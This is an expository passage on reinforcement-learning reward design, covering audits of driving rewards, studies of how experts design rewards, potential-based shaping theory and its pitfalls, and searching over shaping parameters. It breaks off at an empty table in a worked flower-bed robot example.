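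Discounting makes returns harder to estimate by eye. Driving agents often act every tenth of a second, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 23 seconds ahead counts for about a tenth of its value, and one 69 seconds ahead for about a thousandth. A designer who thinks of 0.99 as nearly 1 may not realise that the agent gives almost no weight to a collision more than a minute away.

### Checking published driving rewards

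Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. They devised eight checks for reward functions. Four can show that a reward is faulty. These test whether it mixes in hints about how to drive, whether it ranks drives as people would, how much risk it makes worthwhile, and whether trained agents have found loopholes. The other four look for warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

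To check the rankings, they calculated the undiscounted return for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and for a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return, although one of the seven came from a racing video game, where safety matters less.

One of these rewards came with CARLA, an open driving simulator. It gives 1 per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h gained, and subtracts up to 2 each for straying onto the pavement or into the other lane. Collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a weight of −0.00002, so wrecking the car reduces the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a successful drive returns 1,003, a crash at the halfway point returns about 501, and staying parked returns 0. Driving safely is therefore still the best choice for an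 agent that can do it, but an agent that cannot also gets a higher return by driving than by staying parked, however likely it is to crash.

In another paper, the reward penalised the car for every second it spent below its desired speed. Over a six-minute time limit, these penalties lowered the return for staying parked to about −3,711, compared with +175 for the crash.

The remaining two rewards put the crash below staying parked, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each one makes worthwhile. One of them trained a car to cross an intersection. It gives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. If a crossing takes 4 seconds and the time limit is 20, the returns are:

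- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying put: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Let p be the chance of crossing safely. Driving and staying put have the same expected return when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, so the agent does better by driving as long as it crashes on fewer than 16.5% of attempts, or about one in six. For a 20-metre crossing, that is one crash every 110 metres.

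The other reward, the strictest of the nine, favours driving unless the car crashes more than about once per kilometre. That rate is 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

To make the agent stay put whenever the risk is above one crash in a million crossings, the penalty would have to be about 1.8 million, far more than the 10 that may look severe next to a reward of 1. Even a penalty that large might not work, because some algorithms clip large rewards before learning from them, a problem that Knox's lecture also mentions.

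A designer could object that an agent facing such a penalty would learn to stay parked before it learned to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Their figures measure what the rewards favour, not how the trained cars drove, and leave out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training.

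Thirteen of the 19 rewards included hints about how to drive, such as a bonus for overtaking or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane penalty discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these thirteen papers in detail, and none separated the hints from the definition of success.

### Tuning by trial and error

Researchers on eight of the papers described how they had designed their rewards, and all used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched what it did, and changed the weights or terms until satisfied. This process tends to catch spectacular failures, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes. But designers stop once one agent, trained with one algorithm, looks good enough, and the process doesn't require them to check what the reward implies about a one-in-six chance of a crash.

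Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate for tuning a training aid that is separate from the definition of success. They also accept it for revising that definition when a designer watches an agent and realises that the definition missed something, as in Sorg's example of the car on the shoulder.

Only one of the ten papers fully specified its problem, by stating the reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and step length. The step length matters because, at the intersection, halving it to 0.1 seconds without changing the rewards would double the penalty for waiting and raise the acceptable crash rate from 16.5% to about 24%.

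### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then watched 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session.

The task was a version of the hunger-and-thirst grid world from Singh and colleagues. It used the same metric, the number of steps without hunger, counted over 200-step episodes. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the rewards for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They had to train at least three agents, and the ten with the best results earned a bonus.

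Participants could have used the metric itself as a correct reward, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added extra guidance.

Booth and colleagues calculated the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well on the metric as the best possible policy. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. Participants had to write a reward that worked for every layout, so 53% of them failed.

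The main cause was that 83% of the participants scored each state separately, by how good it seemed. One of them reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (+1), being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good (+0.3), being thirsty but not hungry was worse (−0.35), and being both was worst (−1). This is a sensible ranking of the states, but the optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

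A rough calculation shows why. At the water, the agent earns 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step, so it can eat for about ten steps before it has to go back. Even if it never becomes thirsty on the way there, the round trip returns about

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

That is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, less than half of what the agent earns by staying at the water.

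Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards accumulate, and noticing this did not always prevent them from writing a wrong reward. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant submitted a reward function that gave +0.5 for that state. With food and water in opposite corners, the optimal policy was to stay hungry but not thirsty.

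### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Trial and error can also overfit a reward, so that it works well with the algorithm and settings used for testing but worse than an alternative across a wider range. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task. They ranked the rewards by the metric, changed the discount factor or the learning rate, and ranked them again. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another.

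They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants wrote. The values ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the metric itself.

To look for overfitting, the researchers used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward each person had tried. They counted a final reward as overfitted if an earlier one beat it by at least 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 training episodes with any of the three algorithms. Of 22 participants, 15 (68%) had overfitted. This count leaves out eight others who had tried only one reward or submitted one that failed even in the easy layout. One person abandoned a reward that gave about 28 hunger-free steps per episode with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that gave about 0.2.

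The threshold is fairly low, at four steps in an episode of 200. The test also doesn't account for the algorithm each participant had chosen, so it shows that people passed over rewards that worked better in other set-ups, but not that their final choice was the best for their own. The comparison of rankings is stronger evidence, and it applies equally to automatic procedures that tune weights with a single algorithm.

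### One reward for each environment

Reward design is difficult partly because the designer must find one set of reward weights that works in many situations. A change that fixes a robot's behaviour on one map may spoil it on another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then use a program to combine them.

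Averaging the weights would not work, because many weights can produce the same behaviour on a single map. In the flower-bed example, suppose the detour on one map adds two steps and the robot should take it. The designer writes w = 3, but any penalty above 2 would do. On another map, the detour adds twelve steps and the robot should cross the bed. The designer writes w = 5, but any penalty below 12 would do. The two weights differ, but any true penalty between 2 and 12 would produce the intended behaviour on both maps. A third map, where the robot should accept a ten-step detour, would narrow the range to between 10 and 12.

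The method makes this reasoning probabilistic. It builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which treats a written reward as evidence about the true one. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes weights v for a given environment is taken to be

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · R_w(path_v))

Here path_v is the best path under the written weights, R_w is that path's score under the true weights, and β is how reliable the designer is. The program multiplies these probabilities across all the environments, and by a prior, to find which true weights are plausible. The robot then plans with the average of those weights.

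Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person, a vase and a table. Participants used sliders to adjust the reward weights, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together. Working on each environment separately took 51.4% less time on average. It also reduced regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible path, by 69.8% in new environments.

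The benefit of separate design depended on how well the problem could be divided. In grid-world studies with five types of terrain, separate design did better than joint design when each map contained three or four types. The two did about equally well when every map contained all five, because the designer then had to balance all five on every map. The time saving was significant with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

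The participants were online crowdworkers, not engineers. The researchers showed them the path the robot should take, so the studies measure how well people turn a known behaviour into weights. A designer who has not yet decided what the robot should do would also have to work that out for each map.

### Scoring a reward before training

A designer can also test a reward against people's judgements without training an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or lotteries between trajectories, and the program ranks the same set by expected return. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's tau:

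σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q).

For example, suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

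The coefficient counts every pair equally, even though the only disagreement here is about whether to accept a 10% chance of a crash. The score also depends on what the person ranks. The intersection reward orders success, staying put and crashing correctly, so it would score a perfect 1 on those three drives. Its tolerance for risk would affect the score only if the person also ranked a suitable lottery.

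Muslimani and colleagues used the hungry-and-thirsty task again in a study with 11 practitioners, who saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their mental workload at 3.19, 1.96 and 1.83 in these three conditions. The time saved was not statistically significant and excluded the time needed to produce a ranking.

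The conditions were favourable because the "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that the researchers used to judge the agents. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, where a person had judged the trajectories by watching videos. Eleven practitioners chose eight weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft should land on a pad. The weights covered distance to the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, the use of two kinds of engine, crashing and landing safely. All the participants could see the returns that their weights gave to 15 pairs of trajectories, and six also saw the coefficient.

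Agents trained on the final weights from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the other group. The group with the coefficient also had a lower workload, at 2.81 against 4.07. Participants still changed their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it. Correct weights existed, since the simulator's standard reward led to a successful landing every time.

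With so few participants, the averages don't show how widely the results varied. In the group without the coefficient, four rewards never produced a landing on the pad and the fifth did so in 99% of trials. In the other group, three rewards succeeded in at least 99% of trials and the rest in 60%, 17% and 0%. Two participants, one from each group, gave distance the wrong sign and so rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. Neither of their rewards ever produced a landing there.

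A higher coefficient did not always mean a better agent. One reward with a coefficient of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while another with 0.62 always did. The 2026 paper also trains a program to find weights that maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, using 148 human comparisons. Those weights reached 70%, about the same as the weights people chose with the coefficient's help.

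The reward that succeeded in 17% of trials had a coefficient of 0.73, the fourth highest of the eleven. The participant who wrote it had set seven of the weights to 0 and given 1,000 points for a safe landing. Agents trained on this reward may have landed safely away from the pad, since the reward did not depend on where they landed, or they may have received the 1,000 points too rarely to learn from them. The coefficient cannot be used to detect the second problem, because it only compares returns on existing trajectories.

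## When does added reward speed up learning without changing the goal?

A reward can express a task exactly and still be useless for training if the agent never receives it. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for opening a gate and 0 for everything else, and the gate opens only after one sequence of 20 moves, with four choices per move. A robot that moves at random opens it about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Until the robot first opens the gate, every attempt returns 0, so the agent can't use the returns to tell which policies are better.

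Even after a first success, learning can be slow. A simple learner updates the value of each state from the value of the next, so the first success raises only the value of the state just before the gate opened. The second success can raise the value of the state before that, and information about the gate takes at least 20 successes to reach the start. Many algorithms pass values back faster, but they all still need a first success.

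The usual remedy is a *shaping function*, f, which rewards the agent for partial progress. The agent trains on R + f, but the designer still judges it by R. The term comes from psychology. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes how B. F. Skinner trained a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

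In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

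Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explained what was wrong with such shaping functions and how to avoid the problem. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on that paper, reduces the bicycle to a row of four positions with the goal at the end. Each move along the row costs 1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to every forward move before the last one. A move forward and back again now earns a profit of 1, so the best policy is to repeat it for ever. Subtracting 3 from every backward move removes the profit:

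| Move | Task reward | With 3 added for progress | With 3 also subtracted for retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

In the last column, a wasted round trip costs exactly what it costs in the original task.

### The theorem

The general form of this repair is *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a fixed score, Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential at each step:

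f(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a function to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof is short. Over three steps, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. For an episode of N steps, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of 0, this is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. In a task that never ends, the last term approaches 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given starting state.

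In the bicycle example, the four positions can have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 for the goal. Riding straight from the first position returns −3 + 100 = 97 without shaping and 106 with it. Adding one round trip lowers these returns to 95 and 104. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) = 9 to the return in both cases.

The same holds from every state, so shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and doesn't change which action is best. As Klassen points out, the identity holds for any policy, not just an optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy under R + f is also nearly optimal under R.

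The γ in the formula matters. Take two states with potentials of 3 and 6 and a discount factor of 0.9. Going from the first to the second and back earns 2.4 and then −3.3, a discounted total of −0.57. Without the γ, the added rewards would be +3 and then −3. Because the penalty comes one step later, it counts for only 2.7, so the agent gains 0.3 on every round trip.

### A head start

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can help only by changing how the agent finds that policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how this works for learners that keep a table of action values. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). The two agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state.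 The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about how good each state is, which the agent corrects as it learns.

The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy. In the bicycle example, these values are 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 for the goal. With these as potentials, a forward move earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, a backward move earns −2, and the final move earns 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, so the agent can recognise a mistake from the next reward.

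A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can be enough. For a grid where each step costs 1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. There, one potential was

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals already reached and t is an estimate of the total journey time. If t is 40, the potential rises from −36 at the start to −4 once the agent has all four flags. The state has to include the flags collected so far, since the potential depends on them.

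### What a potential cannot add

Potential-based shaping cannot correct a mistake in R. In the flower-bed example with w = 1, the direct route returned −4 and the detour the designer wanted returned −5. Suppose the designer tries to fix this with a potential of −20 for the flower-bed tile and 0 for every other tile. The robot loses 20 when it steps onto the bed and gets 20 back when it steps off. The returns are still −4 and −5, so the robot still takes the direct route over the flowers.

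Potential-based shaping can guide a learner without changing which policies are optimal. It therefore cannot spoil a good reward, but it also cannot correct a bad one or add anything to the specification. A shaping function meant to express part of the intention, such as keeping off the flowers, must be able to change which policy is optimal. Its parameters then affect what the agent finally does, and a wrong value can produce the wrong behaviour however long the agent trains. The parameters of a potential mainly affect how quickly the agent learns, although they can still influence the result if training stops early.

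This distinction would have helped the participant in the study by Booth and colleagues whose scores made it optimal to stay at the water forever. If the participant had used the task metric as R and the same scores as potentials, staying at the water would have earned no positive reward. The scores might still have been a poor guide for learning, but they could not have changed the optimal policy.

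### The converse and its exceptions

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse. If a shaping function does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment and task in which adding it changes the optimal policy. Without discounting, this happens because shaping rewards that are not differences in potential can give two routes between the same pair of states different totals. If an environment has just these two routes, and the task reward slightly favours the one with the lower shaping total, adding the shaping rewards can make the other route optimal.

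Despite the converse, other shaping functions can be harmless in some environments. If the bicycle could only move forward, for example, adding 3 for progress would be harmless. A designer who knows the environment can therefore sometimes use a simpler bonus safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, the original converse also relies on an assumption about the possible transitions, which Jenner and colleagues weakened in 2022.

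*Novelty bonuses* reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. They help agents find rare rewards, but they can make exploring more rewarding than finishing the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of work up to August 2026, describes a correction called ADOPS, which uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look as good as the best one. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, ADOPS kept the benefit of the bonus, while earlier corrections in potential-based form did no better than exploring without a bonus. The proof for ADOPS assumes that training settles on stable policies.

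### How the episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves a final term, γᴺΦ(s_N). If an episode can end in several places, the agent's actions determine which potential is left over. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped returns are:

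- first: 1,000γ
- second: 100 + 10γ

The first is higher whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), so with almost any discount factor used in practice, the agent learns to prefer the worthless state.

Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends solves the problem. An agent that has gained shaping reward by moving to states with high potential then loses that reward at the end. Grześ earlier suggested setting the shaping reward to zero on the last move, but this does not solve the problem, because the same difference in potential can occur one move earlier.

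This also applies to episodes that end because time runs out. Suppose the garden robot's potential is higher near the door, and each episode stops after 100 steps. Unless the designer sets the potential of the robot's final tile to 0, the robot keeps a bonus for being near the door at step 100. The same tile can have its usual potential when the robot crosses it partway through an episode.

### Learning the potential

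If the ideal potential is the value of each state, the agent can try to learn a potential as it trains. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, divide the environment into a fine grid and a coarse one. The agent learns its behaviour on the fine grid while also learning a value for each coarse cell, and it uses these values as potentials to shape the reward on the fine grid.

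Each time the agent crosses into a new coarse cell or receives a reward, it updates the value of the cell it was in:

V(z) ← (1 − α)V(z) + α(r + γᵗV(z′))

Here z and z′ are the old and new cells, r is the reward for the coarse learner, t is the number of steps since the last update, and α controls the size of the update. On a 20-by-20 grid split into 5-by-5 blocks, going from one corner to the opposite corner takes at least 38 steps but crosses only six block boundaries. Information about the goal can therefore spread much faster through the coarse grid, and the shaping reward passes it on to the fine grid.

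If the coarse values all start at 0 and the only reward is at the goal, though, the shaping reward is 0 until the agent first gets there. Learning a potential in this way spreads information about a success to other states, but doesn't help the agent reach the goal for the first time.

Grześ and Kudenko's second method can give guidance earlier. It is for R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and treats anything it has not yet tried as leading to high reward. The method calculates potentials from a map on which every move is possible, and revises them as the agent discovers which moves are blocked. These optimistic potentials suit R-max because it keeps its theoretical guarantees under shaping if no potential is lower than the true value of its state.

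A simpler approach uses the agent's current value estimates as potentials. Bahrpeyma reports that Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) did this and trained agents faster across a suite of Atari games. They proved that the method converges for agents that store values in a table, but the proof doesn't cover the neural networks used for Atari.

### When potentials change during training

A learned potential changes while the agent is using it, so the original theorem, which assumes a fixed Φ, no longer applies directly. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012. The shaping reward must use the potential in force when the agent left the old state and the one in force when it arrived in the new state:

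f = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The terms then cancel as before, because the agent leaves each state with the same potential it arrived with.

A designer can easily break this rule by accident. For example, a designer who wants strong guidance at first and less later might multiply the whole shaping reward by a weight that falls over time. Suppose two states have potentials of 0 and 3, there is no discounting, and the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 between two moves. The agent gains 3 by going to the second state and loses only 1.5 by coming back, so it gains 1.5 from the round trip. Applying the weight to each potential instead removes this gain, because the agent then gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on the first move and loses 1.5 on the second.

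Bahrpeyma adds a second condition about what the potential depends on. If the potential depends only on the state and the time, adding time to the state gives an ordinary MDP to which the theorem applies. If it depends on the learner's changing estimates, the state would have to include those estimates too, and a proof for that much larger problem does not automatically show that the original problem's optimal policy is unchanged.

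### Turning advice into potentials

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to score states. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states and gives that action a potential of 1 in both. Without discounting, an agent that takes the action in one state and then in the other receives an added reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for the first move, so that reward does not encourage the action.

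Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to let the expert write any reward, A, for taking an action in a state, and to have the program find potentials that reproduce it. The agent learns a second set of values, Φ, for actions in states, using −A as the reward. Once these values settle, they satisfy, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The left side has the potential-based form, and the right side is the expert's advice.

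Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, where the advice was a bonus for every move right or down. An agent that received the bonus directly got worse with training, because it found a way to collect the bonus repeatedly without going to the goal. An agent using their method learned faster than one without advice. They also argued that the method could never change the optimal policy.

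The converse gives reason to doubt that claim, because if the shaping reward can come to equal any advice, it can equal advice that changes the optimum. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in the 2015 proof. These potentials depend on the action as well as the state, so shaping changes the values of different actions by different amounts. To recover the original preferences, the agent has to add the current Φ(s, a) back to each action's value before choosing. The 2015 proof used the initial potentials, which were all 0, so there seemed to be nothing to add. But the initial potentials are correct only for the first move.

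For example, suppose a good action has a task value of 1 and a bad one has 0.3, and their potentials, set from bad advice, are 0 and −1. Shaping subtracts each action's potential from its value, so the values become 1 and 1.3, and the agent chooses the bad action. Adding the potentials back restores the values to 1 and 0.3.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the error on a two-by-two grid with an expert that rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. The corrected version did, but when the advice was good, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. This happened because the corrected agent adds back the latest potentials, while its learned values still reflect older ones. With good advice, the potentials of the recommended actions keep falling, so the correction penalises those actions.

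The original tests could not expose the problem because they had used only good advice. An agent given good advice would learn quickly whether or not the method protected it from bad advice.

Behboudian and colleagues propose leaving the reward unchanged and using the advice to influence which action the agent chooses. This influence falls steadily to zero, after which the agent relies only on what it has learned from R. The agent reached the optimal policy despite bad advice, and learned faster with good advice on both the large grid and a pole-balancing task. But the researchers chose how quickly the influence faded to suit the advice. On the small grid, it lasted 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess how long its influence should last.

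### What survives in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, the agent stores its value estimates or its policy in a neural network, so an update for one state also changes the network's outputs for others. The theorem still holds, because it concerns only which policies are optimal. But it does not guarantee that a network trained on the shaped reward will reach an optimal policy, or reach one sooner. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Gupta and colleagues (2023) in which potential-based shaping made performance substantially worse in some settings.

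Details of the potential that don't change the optimal policy can still affect training. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent moves from a state with a potential of 100 to a better one with 100.5. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 100.5 − 100 = −0.505, a penalty for making progress. Lowering both potentials by 100 changes it to +0.495. The advantage of moving forward over moving back is the same in both cases, so the optimal policy is too, but the learner receives very different rewards early in training. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that shifting the potential measurably affects deep learners. In episodic tasks, the potentials of final states have to stay at 0, so the designer can shift only the others. If a network learns the potentials, the program must set the final ones to 0 explicitly.

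Another difficulty comes from *replay*, in which an algorithm stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them. If the potential has changed since the agent collected a transition, the stored shaping reward is out of date. Updating only the arrival potential breaks the cancellation, so the guarantee no longer holds. Recalculating both potentials with the current Φ gives a shaping function that is valid at that moment but changes at the next update. Keeping the original reward preserves the cancellation along the original trajectory, but each training sample mixes rewards from many versions of Φ. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which approach works best.

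Bahrpeyma also classified 21 methods that revise a shaping function during training. Six have proofs that they preserve the exact optimum, and all six revise the function from the agent's experience, such as its value estimates. Six other methods revise it according to how well the agent performs, and none of those has such a proof. The review is not a systematic survey, and no theorem rules out a performance-based method that preserves the optimum. A designer could have a program adjust the parameters of Φ according to the task metric and calculate every shaping reward from Φ in the required form. This might shorten training, but it could not correct a mistake in R.

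## How can search over training runs set the parameters of a shaping function?

A designer who wants shaping to correct a mistake in R has to give up the potential-based form and its guarantee. The shaping function f_w can then take any form, such as a penalty of w for each flower-bed tile. A program can choose w by training many agents with different values and keeping the value whose agent scores highest on the task metric M.

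### The reward design problem

Let A be a learning algorithm with fixed settings and a fixed amount of training, so that A(R + f_w) is the policy it produces when it trains on R plus the shaping function. The reward design problem is to find

w* = arg max M(A(R + f_w))

where "arg max" means the value of w that makes the score as high as possible. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, call this the optimal reward problem. Their M is the average reward per step that the designer receives over an endless run, while the agent learns from a separate reward of its own. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, use the name "reward design problem" and let the search range over all reward functions. The problem is an example of bilevel optimisation, because computing M for a single w means solving another optimisation problem, which is to train the agent.

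The answer depends on the algorithm A because A is part of the formula. According to Sorg, a separate training reward helps when the agent is limited, for example if it can plan only a few steps ahead.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the best reward in a set does at least as well as the designer's own if the set includes the designer's own. Here that means including a w for which f_w is zero. The guarantee covers only the true maximum, so a search that tries a limited number of values and scores each on a few noisy runs can still end with a worse reward than the one it started from.

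### Why limited learners need different rewards

In the hungry-and-thirsty grid world, the best training reward penalised thirst although the metric did not include it. Singh and colleagues also tested agents in a grid with two boxes. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. The metric is the number of meals eaten. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its score in that time.

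The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore practised opening boxes before they held food, and it was ready to eat when the food appeared. An agent whose reward depended only on meals had to learn about the boxes from step 10,000 onwards. The best reward also led the agent to walk back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close and the walk is usually shorter, so using both boxes provides more meals than using one. Agents with the meal-based reward mostly waited beside a single box.

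Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how limited the agent was. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, and whenever it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird learns a model of its world and uses it to plan d steps ahead. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. If the worm is more than d steps away, the bird predicts zero reward for every plan and moves at random.

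The researchers added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current state:

bonus = w(1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. The bonus is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago and 0.9w for one it took ten steps ago, so it explores the corridors systematically.

Sorg and colleagues tuned the reward separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9. The bonus made no difference at depth 0, because a bird that doesn't plan acts randomly under any reward, or from depth 8 onwards, because the bird could always plan as far as the worm. It helped at the depths in between, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

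In another experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could not see the worm until it reached it. With the designer's reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate one every 167. The tuned reward gave a weight of 0.989 to the bonus and 0.147 to eating a worm. Those weights badly misstate what the designer wanted, but they suited this particular bird, which ate a worm every 13 steps. A more capable bird that kept track of where it had already looked needed about 9.

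### The outer loop on the flower-bed robot

These experiments tried large numbers of reward functions and kept the best. A more economical search uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. The outer loop has five steps:

1. Propose one or more values of w.
2. Train an agent on R + f_w for each value.
3. Score each trained agent on M, leaving out the shaping reward.
4. Add the values and scores to the record, and use the record to choose the next proposals.
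5. Repeat until the training budget runs out, then keep the best result.

On the first flower-bed map, the direct route returned −3 − w and the detour returned −5. Let M be 1 if the robot reaches the door without treading on the flowers and 0 otherwise, and suppose training always finds the route with the higher return. The robot switches to the detour at w = 2, so M is 0 for w below 2 and 1 for w above 2.

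A gradient method would increase w if a slightly larger w gave a higher M. At w = 1, 1.9 or 50, a slightly larger w leaves M unchanged. The slope is zero everywhere except at w = 2, where M jumps and the slope is undefined. A gradient method would therefore stay wherever it started. Search needs only the scores, and if it draws values of w at random between 0 and 10, on average four out of five will be above 2.

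This metric is too crude for the designer's actual intention, though. It gives the same score to w = 3 and w = 300, although a robot trained with w = 300 would accept a detour of 299 extra steps. The designer wanted the robot to accept ten extra steps and refuse eleven. A better M would use twenty maps, on which the detour adds 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 steps, and measure the share of maps where the robot takes the intended route. A search that trains four robots at a time might then go like this:

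| Batch | w | Maps where the robot takes the detour | M |
|---|---|---|---|
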